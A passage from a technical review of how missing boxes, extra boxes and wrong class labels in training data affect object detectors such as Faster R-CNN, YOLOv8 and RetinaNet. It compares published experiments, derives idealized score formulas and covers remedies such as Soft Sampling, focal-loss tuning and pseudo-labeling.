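Anyone who notices the problem can easily fix it by multiplying the threshold by 1 − m. The resulting thresholds, 0.35 and 0.25 here, restore all three cars and still exclude the shadow. Wu and colleagues advise tuning the threshold separately for each class when labels are missing. This tuning requires validation images with complete labels. If they have the same gaps as the training images, correct detections of unlabeled cars count as false alarms, and the tuning will favor a threshold that is too high.

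### Training methods that make it worse

Some detectors train mainly on the examples they currently get wrong. This normally helps, because most background is easy to classify and they learn little from it. But an unlabeled car is treated as background, so when the detector correctly gives it a high score, that counts as a mistake.

Online hard example mining (OHEM) trains only on the candidate regions with the highest current loss. Suppose the detector gives an unlabeled car a score of 0.9 and a patch of road 0.05. If both count as background, their losses are 2.30 and 0.05, so OHEM will almost always pick the car.

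In the model above, this amounts to giving regions on unlabeled objects w times the weight of regions on labeled ones. The score of a clear object then becomes

p = (1 − m) / (1 − m + wm)

With 30 percent of the objects unlabeled, equal weights give a score of 0.70, as before. Giving unlabeled objects three times the weight of labeled ones lowers the score to 0.44, and giving them a quarter of the weight raises it to 0.90 (calculated here).

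Braun and colleagues trained R-FCN with and without OHEM. With complete labels, the miss rates were nearly equal, at 12.1 and 12.2 percent. After they deleted 25 percent of the boxes, the miss rate rose by 3.0 points with OHEM and by 1.7 points without it. The damage isn't always large. Chadwick and Newman's SSD was also trained on hard negatives, three for every positive, and kept more than 80 percent of its AP with half the boxes missing.

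Lin and colleagues' focal loss keeps every region but changes the weights. For a region that counts as background and has the object score s, the loss is

−s^γ log(1 − s)

leaving out a constant factor. The setting γ controls how strongly training concentrates on hard examples, and γ = 0 gives the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Under cross-entropy, the unlabeled car in the example has about 45 times the loss of the patch of road. With γ = 2, it has about 14,500 times the loss (both calculated here). Ordinary background is so plentiful that it still matters in total, but any single unlabeled object now has a much larger influence.

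Focal loss lowers the scores further. In the model with 30 percent of objects unlabeled, a clear object's score settles at about 0.58 when γ is 2, instead of 0.70 (calculated here without the constant factor). The ranking would stay the same with unlimited data, but in practice, large errors from a limited number of images can disturb what the detector learns about the class.

Adhikari, Peltomäki and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Label Noise on Robustness of Deep Neural Network Object Detectors*, compared focal loss with cross-entropy while removing training boxes. Focal loss was more sensitive to the missing boxes, but raising γ made it more robust. With suitable settings, the detectors tolerated up to 50 percent missing labels. A high γ may help because it weakens the penalty on medium scores. At a score s of 0.5, the focal loss factor s^γ is 0.25 when γ is 2 but only 0.03 when γ is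 5, so training does little to push an unlabeled object's score down further.

How a detector weights its background examples probably matters more than its number of stages. Zhang and colleagues argue that one-stage detectors are more vulnerable to missing boxes because most of them use either hard-example mining or every region in the image. Their RetinaNet did lose more on Pascal VOC with 39 percent of boxes missing (9.4 points) than Wu and colleagues' Fast R-CNN did with 40 percent missing (6.7 points), but the two experiments differed in other ways. In Michielsen's tests, the two-stage Faster R-CNN lost 12 percent of its score when a tenth of the boxes were missing, much more than the one-stage YOLOv8, although Faster R-CNN had only one run.

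### Reducing the weight of doubtful background

To avoid training on unlabeled objects as background, Wu and colleagues applied Girshick's lower limit, using only negatives with an IoU of at least 0.1 with some labeled box. This did worse than ordinary training when 30 or 40 percent of boxes were missing and better only at 50 percent. The limit excludes most unlabeled objects, but it also excludes most real background, so the detector never learns to reject a bottle that looks like a pedestrian unless the bottle is next to a labeled object.

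Soft Sampling keeps all the background but gives the doubtful part less weight. A background region whose highest IoU with any labeled box is o gets the weight

w(o) = a + (1 − a) exp(−b exp(−co))

with a = 0.25, b = 50 and c = 20. The weight is 0.25 for a region that touches no labeled box, 0.55 at an IoU of 0.2 and 0.91 at 0.3 (calculated here).

| Boxes deleted | Usual training | Only negatives near a label | Soft Sampling | Deleted objects ignored |
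|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76.75 | 74.68 | 78.24 | 79.26 |
| 40% | 74.62 | 73.99 | 76.78 | 77.50 |
| 50% | 69.11 | 71.41 | 73.50 | 74.54 |

As the noise rate rises, Soft Sampling recovers 59, 75 and 81 percent of the mAP (at IoU 0.5) lost to false background. It can't replace the lost positives, so it recovers only about a third of the total mAP loss, by this report's calculation. A variant that lowers the weight of background regions that an earlier detector scored highly did slightly worse, and it requires training twice.

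The method also worked on labels that were incomplete from the start. On 50 classes of Open Images, a very large dataset with many unlabeled objects, it raised mAP from 42.57 to 45.92 percent. Using only negatives near a label lowered mAP to 40.06 percent.

Zhang and colleagues' background recalibration loss goes further and reverses the training signal for suspicious regions. It applies to anchors whose IoU with every labeled box is below 0.1. If such an anchor has an object score below 0.5, training treats it as background as usual. If the score is higher, training assumes that the detector is right and the label is missing, and uses the loss for a positive example:

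- s < 0.5: −α s^γ log(1 − s)
- s ≥ 0.5: −α (1 − s)^γ log s

The factor α sets the weight of these anchors. With 65 percent of the boxes missing, the reversal alone raised RetinaNet's mAP at IoU 0.5 only from 59.8 to 60.8 percent. Cutting the anchors' weight to a tenth brought it to 66.1 percent, while cutting it to a hundredth went too far and gave 63.1 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving doubtful background less weight, as Soft Sampling does.

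With 39 percent of boxes missing, the method raised mAP from 67.4 to 71.7 percent, recovering just under half the total drop (calculated here). On COCO with half the boxes missing, it raised mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 from 23.7 to 32.7 percent. When the labels were complete, it lowered the score by 1.5 points on Pascal VOC and 0.7 on COCO.

### Replacing the missing labels

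Other methods also try to recover the lost positives, usually by having a detector label the objects it finds and then training on these pseudo-labels. But a detector trained on very few labels makes many mistakes, which then become training labels.

*SparseDet* (Suri, Rambhatla et al., 2022) limits that risk by sorting regions into three groups. Regions that match a label and regions that look like background are trained on as usual. The third group is regions that the first stage scores as likely objects but that match no label. For these, the detector is trained only to produce similar internal features in the original image and an altered copy, such as one with different brightness, and not to predict background. Detections with scores above 0.9 also become extra labels for the altered copy.

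A detector trained on complete COCO labels reached an mAP of 40.9 percent, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. With 30, 50 and 70 percent of each class's boxes missing, SparseDet reached 38.2, 35.9 and 32.7 percent. Co-mining, an earlier method that uses predictions from each of two views of an image to supplement the labels for the other, reached 36.4, 32.8 and 24.9 percent.

Part of this lead seems to come from a stronger network. In the supplement to *SparseDet*, Suri and colleagues compared methods that used the same backbone, the part of the network that extracts image features. For this comparison, they chose some of the classes in each image and deleted every box belonging to those classes.

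| Method, same backbone | 30% missing | 50% missing | 70% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Sampling | 34.0 | 31.4 | 27.3 |
| Earlier pseudo-label method | 35.0 | 32.8 | 29.0 |
| SparseDet | 35.9 | 33.1 | 28.9 |

SparseDet's advantage over plain pseudo-labels shrinks from 0.9 points to 0.3 and then disappears. Soft Sampling, which adds no labels, stays within two points of the best method throughout.

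The rule for choosing which boxes to delete also affects the results. Suri and colleagues found at least five such rules in use. With 70 percent of boxes missing, SparseDet scored 32.7 percent when they deleted boxes across the whole dataset and 35.3 percent when they deleted whole classes within each image.

Image-level labels, which name the classes in an image without locating them, are cheaper than boxes and can also compensate for some missing ones. Xu, Bai and Ghanem (2019) combined the two in *Missing Labels in Object Detection*. If an image has the label "car" but no car box, the label is evidence that a box is missing.

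More recent work has moved toward crowded aerial images, where complete labeling is hardest. Version 1.5 of the DOTA dataset averages 143 objects per image, compared with about seven in COCO, and some remain unlabeled even after a round of relabeling. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *S²Teacher* that labeling only 10 percent of the objects in DOTA gives nearly the same accuracy as labeling all of them. Their method adds pseudo-labels gradually, starting where many confident predictions overlap. It keeps a pseudo-label permanently once it has appeared in the same place several times, and then looks for harder objects. It also gives less weight to background that may contain unlabeled objects.

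Such results make incomplete labeling a reasonable way to save money. In one DOTA image with 411 objects, drawing every box took about 2,708 seconds, and labeling a tenth of them took 306. But objects in aerial scenes often resemble their neighbors, as in rows of parked cars, so a few labels can represent many objects. The saving may be smaller for street scenes, where objects vary more. *LLM-Assisted Semantic Guidance for Sparsely Annotated Remote Sensing Object Detection* (2025) also targets aerial images and uses relations between classes to guide the pseudo-labels.

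Pseudo-labels can restore only objects of classes on the dataset's list. *Towards Sparsely Annotated Open-World Object Detection* (2026) points out that existing methods still train the detector to treat everything else as background. That is correct for a detector that should report only listed classes, but wrong for one that should also notice unfamiliar objects. Its method recovers unlabeled objects of known classes and separately looks for unknown ones, using regions whose predicted meaning changes between two views of the same image.

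## Extra boxes around nothing

Detectors tolerate extra boxes much better than missing ones. In the strongest test, half of the training boxes were false, and the detector lost almost no accuracy.

This is surprising, because an extra box gives both parts of the loss a false target. In Faster R-CNN, even an oddly shaped box on empty road gets at least one positive anchor.

### What random boxes cost

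Bernhard and Schubert (2022), in *Robust Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery with Noisy and Sparse Geo-Annotations*, ran this test on NWPU VHR-10, a set of 800 aerial images with ten classes, such as ships, bridges and tennis courts. They added up to ten boxes to each training image, five on average, with random positions, sizes and classes, which raised the number of training boxes from 2,557 to 5,117. Faster R-CNN's mAP at IoU 0.5 fell from 94.2 to 94.0 percent. Deleting half of the real boxes instead reduced mAP to 85.2 percent.

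The 0.2-point difference comes from the only reported run with extra boxes, so it could be chance. The run also used early stopping, which ends training once accuracy on validation images stops improving, and this may have limited the damage. Even so, an undetected loss of a point or two would be small compared with the 9 points lost to missing boxes.

Other datasets mostly agree:

| Study | Data and detector | Extra boxes, relative to real ones | Metric | Original labels | With extra boxes |
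|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernhard and Schubert | NWPU VHR-10, Faster R-CNN | 100% | mAP, IoU 0.5 | 94.2 | 94.0 |
| Ryoo and colleagues | COCO, Faster R-CNN | 5, 10, 15, 20% | mAP, IoU 0.5 to 0.95 | 37.4 | 37.1, 36.9, 36.6, 36.5 |
| Braun and colleagues | EuroCity Persons, Faster R-CNN | 20, 50% | Log-average miss rate (lower is better) | 9.4 | 9.4, 9.9 |
| Zhu and colleagues | AI-TOD-v2.0, FCOS | Up to 60% | mAP, IoU 0.5 to 0.95 | 15.8 | Less than 2 points lower |
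| Michielsen | Pascal VOC, YOLOv8, small extra boxes | 10 to 50% | mAP, IoU 0.5 to 0.95 | About 54 | 53.4 to 54.5 |
| Chadwick and Newman | KITTI, SSD | About 5, 9% | AP for cars, IoU 0.7 | 62.9 | 56.0, 58.7 |

On COCO, extra boxes did the least harm of the four error types. At a noise rate of 20 percent, they lowered the score by 0.9 points, compared with 1.3 for missing boxes. Ryoo and colleagues found no sign that training on boxes around nothing made the detector report more objects that aren't there. In their breakdown of errors at IoU 0.5, the possible gain from removing detections of plain background stayed at 4.0 points. The largest change was in the possible gain from correcting classes, which rose from 3.8 to 4.1.

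Chan and colleagues ran each experiment 20 times, so they provide the best statistical evidence. On all three of their datasets, adding extra boxes did less harm than any other error they tested, and it was the only error they found to have no significant impact. It slightly worsened the placement of predicted boxes but hardly affected their classes.

Michielsen's YOLOv8 results on Pascal VOC, averaged over three runs, show that even rare classes can withstand many false examples. The extra boxes were spread evenly over the 20 classes, so at the 50 percent level each class received more than 700. "Dining table" received 777 small ones. Deleting half of all the boxes had removed only 192 dining tables, so the false tables were probably at least as numerous as the real ones. Yet every class's scores stayed within a similarly narrow range.

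Large extra boxes, which covered 28 percent of the image on average, also did little harm, although they often overlapped real objects. A quarter of them had an IoU of at least 0.38 with an object. However, YOLOv8 had an advantage in these tests because it had already been trained on COCO, which contains the same everyday objects.

### The exceptions

On KITTI, AP for cars dropped by about seven points when Chadwick and Newman added extra boxes, then partly recovered when they doubled the number of extra boxes. They added only one box per affected image, and KITTI has about 5.3 original boxes per image by Penquitt and colleagues' count, so the two settings increased the number of boxes by only about 5 and 9 percent (calculated here). Each extra box had a random class, so many weren't labeled as cars.

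It is hard to see how so few boxes could directly lower the score by seven points, or why doubling them would help. Chadwick and Newman give one score per setting and don't say how many runs it represents. They also trained a fairly small network without the pretraining that many of the other experiments used, which may have made their results less stable. Both noisy scores are compared with the same clean score, so one lucky clean run would make both losses look too large. The test is weak evidence that the extra boxes do some harm, and it gives little indication of how much.

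The other exception is Michielsen's Faster R-CNN, which lost 18 percent of its score on Pascal VOC when small extra boxes were added at the 10 percent level. Its scores then moved up and down as the noise rate rose. With large extra boxes, it did clearly worse than YOLOv8 at 10 and 20 percent, almost matched it at 30 percent, then declined again. All of these results come from single runs. In other tests, Faster R-CNN lost 0.2 points on NWPU VHR-10, 0.5 on COCO at the same 10 percent rate, and nothing on EuroCity Persons at 20 percent. The 18 percent drop is therefore more likely to come from that training run or setup than from a general weakness of the design.

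On Michielsen's small Brain Tumor dataset, YOLOv8 lost up to 19 percent of its score with small extra boxes and up to 25 percent with large ones, although the loss from large boxes shrank when the noise rate rose from 40 to 50 percent. These results also come from single runs, but the effect may be real. The scans look very similar, so random boxes may repeatedly land on the same kind of tissue. On VisDrone, small extra boxes lowered the score by about 5 percent at the first noise level, with little further change at higher levels, again in a single run.

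### Do extra boxes improve training?

Michielsen concludes that extra boxes regularize YOLOv8. Regularization makes a model fit its training data less closely so that it does better on new data. Random false labels could in principle do this by discouraging the detector from becoming too confident.

The results don't show a regularizing effect. With small extra boxes, the average score over three runs stayed between 0.534 and 0.545, a range about as wide as the 0.01 difference between two sets of runs on clean labels. Regularization should either raise the test score or narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. The test score didn't clearly rise, and Michielsen doesn't compare it with training accuracy. Michielsen also counts the flat scores on VisDrone and Brain Tumor as signs of regularization, but those scores were below the clean result.

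At an IoU threshold of 0.95, however, which accepts only almost perfectly placed boxes, YOLOv8's mAP on Pascal VOC fell from 0.14 to 0.12 at the first noise level and then stayed roughly level. This fits Chan and colleagues' observation that placement gets slightly worse. It also fits how detectors are trained. The classification part trains on a great deal of correctly labeled background, but the box part learns only from positives, and extra boxes can make up a large share of those. The simplest reading is that random extra boxes do YOLOv8 almost no harm beyond making its box placement slightly less precise.

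### Why random boxes cancel out

Random extra boxes fall on unrelated things. One "ship" box may cover grass, another a roof and another a road, while most grass, roofs and roads are correctly treated as background. A detector can fit such labels only by memorizing each one, and that doesn't carry over to new images. Chadwick and Newman use the fact that neural networks learn simple patterns before they memorize individual examples.

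The model from the section on missing boxes can be adapted to show what happens to the scores. Suppose a region with a certain appearance is a real truck with probability q. If it isn't, an extra "truck" box covers it with probability e. With enough training data, its score for "truck" settles at

q + (1 − q)e

If e is the same for every appearance, the score still rises with q, so the order of the predictions and the AP don't change. Missing boxes shrink all the scores toward 0, whereas random extra boxes raise the lowest scores slightly.

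Extra boxes raise the scores of plain background only slightly, even when half the boxes are false. Girshick's second stage trains on 16 positives and 48 negatives per image. If 8 of the positives lie on extra boxes, 8 of the 56 background samples, or 14 percent, have object labels. Spread evenly over the ten classes of NWPU VHR-10, this gives background a score of about 0.014 for each class (calculated here). A clear ship still scores close to 1, because hardly any random box lands on a ship and labels it as another class.

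Random classes help detectors tolerate extra boxes, but they aren't essential. The extra boxes in EuroCity Persons were all placed at random and labeled "pedestrian", and adding one for every two real pedestrians raised the miss rate by only 0.5 points.

### Extra boxes that always cover the same thing

The argument fails if e depends on what the region looks like. Ryoo and colleagues mention annotators who label the truck icon on a traffic sign as a truck, and report that such cases are common in COCO. If annotators do this regularly, most examples of the icon that the detector trains on are positives, rather than background with an occasional false label.

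The next table applies the formula to four kinds of region, using invented probabilities. The random boxes cover 1 percent of all regions that aren't trucks, and the consistent ones cover 80 percent of truck icons and nothing else.

| Region | Probability of a real truck | Score with random extra boxes | Score with consistent extra boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear truck | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Half-hidden truck | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
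| Truck icon on a sign | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| Plain road | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

When the icon is consistently labeled as a truck, the detector scores it higher than a real truck that is half hidden. The number of false boxes hardly matters, as long as they cover most of the icons. In a dataset with 20,000 trucks and 200 icons, 160 false boxes are enough, which is less than 1 percent of the truck labels.

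Ordinary evaluation could easily miss the problem. Suppose the test images contain 100 real trucks and 10 icons, and the detector reports all 110 as trucks, with the icons spread evenly through the ranking. AP for trucks is then about 0.91 instead of 1, which lowers mAP over COCO's 80 classes by about 0.1 points (calculated here). If the test labels contain the same mistake, the false detections count as correct and the score doesn't drop.

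Nobody appears to have measured exactly this case without a trigger, by labeling one kind of harmless object as a listed class at several controlled rates. Chadwick and Newman mention extra boxes with systematic class labels but tested only random ones, and the other injection studies also placed most of their extra boxes at random. (Attackers create the same consistency with a visible pattern, as the section on triggers explains.)

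Braun and colleagues ran a half-trained SSD on their training images and added its 11,000 highest-scoring false alarms as pedestrian labels, equal to 10 percent of the number of real ones. The miss rate rose from 9.4 to 12.7 percent. Five times as many random boxes had raised it by only 0.5 points, so each false alarm raised it about 33 times as much as a random box (calculated here). The false alarms also raised it more than deleting a quarter of the real boxes, which added 2.3 points.

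This strongly suggests that what a box covers matters more than how many boxes there are, but it isn't a clean test of consistent labeling. A fully trained detector mainly mistook clothes, pictures of people and reflections for pedestrians, and the false alarms probably included many of these. But around half of that detector's false alarms touched a real pedestrian or an ignored region. Some of the 11,000 boxes may therefore have been badly placed or duplicate boxes on real people, which are closer to shifted boxes than to boxes around nothing.

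*Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026) examined a related problem, disease labels whose boxes took in a lot of surrounding background, and counted false alarms on images of other plant species. Shrinking the boxes for one disease, botrytis, to a quarter of their area cut its false alarms from 0.686 to 0.108 per image. This suggests that the detector had learned the background inside the boxes as part of the disease. False alarms for another class, "mosaic", also fell, by 44 percent, although its boxes hadn't changed.

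The second study, *Open-Set Semi-Supervised Object Detection* (2022), examines detectors that label new training images themselves. When those images contain objects from classes outside the detector's list, it labels some of them as a listed class, often with high confidence, and then trains on those wrong labels. Self-training improved accuracy much less in this setting than when all the objects belonged to listed classes. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra boxes, but it shows how consistent extra boxes can arise without an attacker.

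Consistent extra boxes may also be harder to clean up. In *Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints* (2026), an automatic check typically found more than 90 percent of missing and extra boxes in four agricultural datasets when 5 percent of the labels were wrong. Such checks often look for labels that disagree with a detector's predictions. A random box on a field stands out, but a detector that has learned to label truck icons as trucks will predict the same false label, so the check will miss it. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) reports that mistakes by the detector used for comparison also mislead its error finder.

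## Wrong class labels

When an annotator labels a bus as a truck, the mistake harms two classes. The bus class loses a correct example, as it would if the box were missing, and the truck class gains a false one. A random extra box usually covers background, but this false example covers a real bus, and other buses will appear in the test images.

A wrong label does less harm than a missing box in one respect, because the detector still learns that the region contains an object. The first stage of Faster R-CNN ignores class names, so it trains exactly as it would on the correct label. Whether a wrong label does more harm overall depends on whether a false example of another class is worse than a false example of background. In most experiments, wrong labels do more harm than missing boxes.

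### Measured losses

On COCO, Ryoo and colleagues found wrong class labels to be the most harmful of the four error types. At a noise rate of 20 percent, wrong labels lowered mAP by 2.4 points, compared with 2.0 for shifted boxes, the next most harmful type. More recently, Kassem Sbeyti, Klein and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of wrong labels in *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection*, using a small one-stage detector, EfficientDet-D0, trained on a tenth of KITTI.

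| Study | Data and detector | Type of flip | Original labels | With wrong labels | Share of score lost at highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryoo and colleagues | COCO, Faster R-CNN | Symmetric | 37.4 | 36.5, 36.0, 35.7, 35.0 at 5, 10, 15, 20% | 6% |
| Michielsen | Pascal VOC, YOLOv8 (three runs) | Symmetric | – | – | 12% (at 50%) |
| Michielsen | Pascal VOC, Faster R-CNN (one run) | Symmetric | – | – | 48% (at 50%) |
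| Zhu and colleagues | AI-TOD-v2.0, FCOS | Symmetric | 15.8 | 16.5, 14.9, 14.6, 13.7 at 10, 20, 30, 40% | 13% |
| Zhu and colleagues | AI-TOD-v2.0, Faster R-CNN | Symmetric | 17.0 | 15.9, 15.7, 15.3, 14.1 at 10, 20, 30, 40% | 17% |
| Chadwick and Newman | KITTI, SSD | Pair, all labels in an image | 62.9 | 50.6, 38.5 at 25, 50% of images | 39% |
| Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues | A tenth of KITTI, EfficientDet-D0 (three runs) | Random | 47.2 | 35.9 at 20% | 24% |

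Michielsen reports these losses only as percentages; the other percentages were calculated for this report. Chadwick and Newman's scores are AP for cars at an IoU threshold of 0.7. The rest are mAP averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. This is presumably true of the 2025 KITTI scores too, since EfficientDet uses that average by default.

If a flipped label removes one example and adds a false one, it should lower a detector's score about as much as a missing box and an extra box together. On COCO, flips lower the score by 0.9, 1.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points at the four noise rates, close to the combined losses of 0.6, 1.1, 1.8 and 2.2 points from missing and extra boxes (sums calculated here).

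The 2025 KITTI results show the same pattern. Deleting 20 percent of the boxes lowered the score by 5.25 points, and adding one random box per image, equal to 19 percent of the real boxes, lowered it by 5.52. The sum, 10.77 points, is close to the 11.25-point drop from flipping 20 percent of the labels (also calculated here). The match may be partly luck, because random extra boxes don't sit on objects as flipped ones do.

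All three losses are much larger than on COCO, probably mostly because the training set had only 598 images and 3,069 objects. The stated noise rate is uncertain. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues report that 86.83 percent of the labels were still correct after they mislabeled 20 percent of the objects, but the expected figure is 80 percent. Even if the random replacement could pick the correct class, only about 83 percent of the labels would be correct with seven equally likely classes. If only 13 percent of the labels were wrong, each wrong label did more harm than the stated rate suggests.

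On Pascal VOC, YOLOv8's performance fell almost linearly as more class labels were flipped, with a 12 percent drop at the 50 percent noise rate. Missing boxes lowered performance by 15 percent at that rate, so flipped labels aren't always the worse error. They were worse at the 30 percent rate, where they lowered performance by about 7 percent, assuming a linear decline, compared with about 4 percent for missing boxes.

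The 48 percent loss for Faster R-CNN is harder to interpret. It also grew steadily, so at a 20 percent noise rate it would have been near 19 percent (calculated here), three times the loss Ryoo and colleagues measured for the same design on COCO. YOLOv8 had already learned everyday objects from COCO and trained for 100 passes through the data, while Faster R-CNN trained for ten. These differences in training may explain most of the fourfold gap between the two detectors' losses.

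Michielsen's actual noise rates may also be lower than the stated ones. The thesis's pseudo-code picks boxes at random and can pick the same box more than once. If the real code works the same way, making half as many picks as there are boxes would change at most about 39 percent of the boxes (calculated for this report).

Michielsen's other two datasets had one run each. On VisDrone's small objects, YOLOv8 lost 12 percent of its score at a 20 percent noise rate and then leveled off. On the Brain Tumor scans, it lost 21 percent at that rate, recovered slightly, and ended 38 percent down.

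Flipping class labels caused the largest loss of any single error type that Chadwick and Newman tried. AP for cars fell from 0.629 to 0.506 when a quarter of the images had all their labels flipped, and to 0.385 when half did. Cars are the most common class in KITTI, and every flipped car was given the same wrong class. That class must have received many false examples, but the AP for cars doesn't measure the damage to it.

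### Flips also disturb the boxes

Wrong class labels make detectors worse at placing boxes and finding objects, as well as at classifying them. Ryoo and colleagues measured each type of error at IoU 0.5 by how many points a detector would gain if that error were corrected. Flipping 20 percent of the labels raised classification error from 3.8 to 4.8 points. Position error rose from 7.0 to 7.6, more than when 20 percent of the boxes were shifted (7.2), and missed-object error rose from 8.0 to 8.7, more than when boxes were missing (8.3).

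Michielsen's results agree when predicted boxes must match the annotated boxes very closely. With 10 percent of the class labels flipped, YOLOv8's mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.95 fell from 0.15 to 0.095.

Ryoo and colleagues suggest that a wrong class label interferes with what the detector learns from correct labels, while missing, extra and misplaced boxes mostly do not. A bus labeled "truck" contradicts every correctly labeled bus and also makes what the detector has learned about trucks less precise.

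### How many labels can be wrong

An idealized classifier shows how much label flipping a class could tolerate in principle. This classifier can tell all the classes apart by appearance, has unlimited training examples, and gives each object the label it has most often seen on objects of that appearance.

With symmetric flips at rate r among C equally common classes, a share 1 − r of the buses keep the label "bus". Each of the other C − 1 labels appears on a share r/(C − 1) of them. *CARE* (2026), which proposes a training method for noisy labels in image classification, defines symmetric noise by the same two formulas. "Bus" remains the most frequent label on buses as long as

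1 − r > r/(C − 1)

which simplifies to

r < 1 − 1/C

If wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes, the correct label remains the most common one until the noise rate reaches 95 percent for the 20 classes of Pascal VOC. At a noise rate of 90 percent, for example, 10 percent of buses are labeled correctly and each wrong label appears on 4.7 percent of them. The limit is 98.75 percent for COCO's 80 classes and 50 percent for two classes.

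Pair flips give all the mislabeled buses the same wrong label, so the number of classes doesn't matter. The condition becomes 1 − r > r, which holds when r is below 50 percent.

*CARE*'s results for ordinary training fit this difference. On 100 classes of very uneven size, accuracy was 70.8 percent with 40 percent symmetric flips and 67.0 percent with 40 percent pair flips. Raising the symmetric rate from 40 to 60 percent lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, while raising the pair rate from 20 to 40 percent lowered it by 10.9. The pair flips in this test changed labels to a similar-looking class, which probably made them more harmful.

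Chadwick and Newman's remedy, co-teaching, also requires most labels to be correct, since otherwise the errors could form the dominant pattern. Two networks train side by side, and each learns only from the examples that are easy for the other, on the assumption that mislabeled examples are harder to learn. With labels flipped in a quarter of the images, co-teaching raised AP for cars from 0.506 to 0.617, almost the score with clean labels. With labels flipped in half of the images, it lowered AP from 0.385 to 0.342, while a version that selected individual objects instead of whole images reached 0.456.

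Real detectors lose accuracy well below these limits. On COCO, flipping 5 percent of the class labels lowers AP by 0.9 points. One reason is that training data is limited. Another is that the limits concern which label scores highest for a single object, whereas AP for a class depends on how all the candidate regions rank against each other.

The next table illustrates this with invented probabilities. The pair rule in *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* gives each class the name of the next one on the list, so "person" becomes "potted plant". The table shows the idealized score for "potted plant" in three regions.

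| Region | Correct labels | 40% symmetric flips, 20 classes | 40% pair flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear potted plant | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Half-hidden plant (60% plant, 40% background) | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Clear person | 0 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Symmetric flips leave the ranking intact. With pair flips, clear persons can outrank half-hidden plants even at a noise rate below 50 percent. Each of these persons counts as a false alarm for "potted plant" and lowers that class's AP. A clear person outranks a region that is a plant with probability q when the noise rate r exceeds q/(1 + q). For a region with a 25 percent chance of being a plant, the threshold is a noise rate of 20 percent.

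### When one class is much larger than another

Below the 95 percent limit, "bus" is still the most common label on real buses. But a detector also learns from other objects mislabeled "bus", and these may outnumber the real buses. If all classes have the same number of objects, buses remain the largest group among the boxes labeled "bus" up to the same limit. If class sizes differ, mislabeled objects from a common class can outnumber the correctly labeled objects of a rare class at a much lower error rate.

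Pascal VOC's class sizes are very uneven. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* uses a cleaned version of the 2012 edition with 43,294 boxes, including 19,330 persons but only 700 buses. If symmetric flips affect a share r of every class, (1 − r) × 700 buses keep their label, and r/19 of all other objects are wrongly labeled as buses. The table shows the expected numbers, calculated for this report.

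| Noise rate | Buses labeled "bus" | Persons labeled "bus" | Other objects labeled "bus" | Wrong share of "bus" labels | Wrong share of "person" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 630 | 102 | 122 | 26% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 560 | 203 | 245 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 350 | 509 | 612 | 76% | 6.1% |

Once the noise rate reaches about 24 percent, most boxes labeled "bus" are mislabeled. Above 41 percent, mislabeled people alone outnumber the real buses among them. The "person" class is hardly affected because it contains thousands of real people and gains only a few mislabeled objects.

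At a 20 percent noise rate, only about 1 percent of persons are labeled "bus", so the idealized classifier could still learn that persons are almost never buses. A real detector has to learn this while also learning what a bus looks like from 560 correct examples and 448 wrong ones.

Pair flips are far worse for a class that comes just after "person" on the list. The other 19 classes average about 1,260 boxes. At a 10 percent noise rate, a class of that size would gain 1,933 boxes of mislabeled persons and keep about 1,135 correct ones. The mislabeled boxes would be the majority above a noise rate of about 6 percent (all calculated here).

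Labeling many people as "potted plant" also makes the errors harder to find. The automatic check in *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* compares each object's label with those of the ten objects that look most like it and flags labels that disagree. With 40 percent symmetric flips, the check reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 0.95. With next-class flips, its score peaked at a noise rate of 10 percent and then settled near 0.6. So many people were labeled "potted plant" that the check misjudged how much of each class was wrong and flagged large numbers of correctly labeled people.

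Michielsen's per-class results fit the calculation. At the 50 percent noise rate, at least 239 persons on average were mislabeled as each of the other classes. "Person" had by far the most corrupted labels, yet its AP fell the least of any class.

Zhu and colleagues' aerial photographs give a less consistent picture. The table shows AP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Class | FCOS, original labels | FCOS, 40% flipped | Faster R-CNN, original labels | Faster R-CNN, 40% flipped |
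|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 24.5 | 24.2 | 24.9 | 20.9 |
| Ship | 43.5 | 38.3 | 25.0 | 21.5 |
| Storage tank | 29.9 | 27.0 | 37.3 | 31.0 |
| Swimming pool | 4.7 | 0.0 | 17.1 | 15.2 |
| Windmill | 1.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 2.8 |

FCOS stopped detecting the rare classes, while its score for vehicles, a very common class, barely changed. But FCOS had hardly learned the rare classes even from correct labels. Faster R-CNN started with a much better score for swimming pools and lost 11 percent of it, compared with 16 percent for vehicles. Flooding seems to harm a class most when the detector can barely recognize it to begin with.

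Uneven class sizes also complicate relabeling. Detectors tend to give common classes higher scores, so replacing each doubtful label with the detector's highest-scoring class would relabel many rare objects as vehicles. Zhu and colleagues instead keep a running average of the scores that objects with each label receive for every class. They ignore an example's class label during training if its score for some other class exceeds three values: its score for the labeled class, the average score for that other class among objects with the same label, and the average score for that other class among objects labeled as that class.

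With 40 percent of the labels flipped, this raised Faster R-CNN's mAP from 14.1 to 16.6, close to the 17.0 it had reached with correct labels. FCOS improved only from 13.7 to 14.7, and its scores on rare classes stayed at or near zero.

Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues correct wrong labels instead of ignoring them. They run a trained detector on several altered copies of each training image, such as blurred or mirrored ones, and adopt the class it predicts consistently. This raised the share of correct labels from 86.83 to 95.70 percent and mAP from 35.91 to 42.55, recovering 59 percent of the mAP lost to wrong labels (calculated here).

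### Confusions that mAP treats alike

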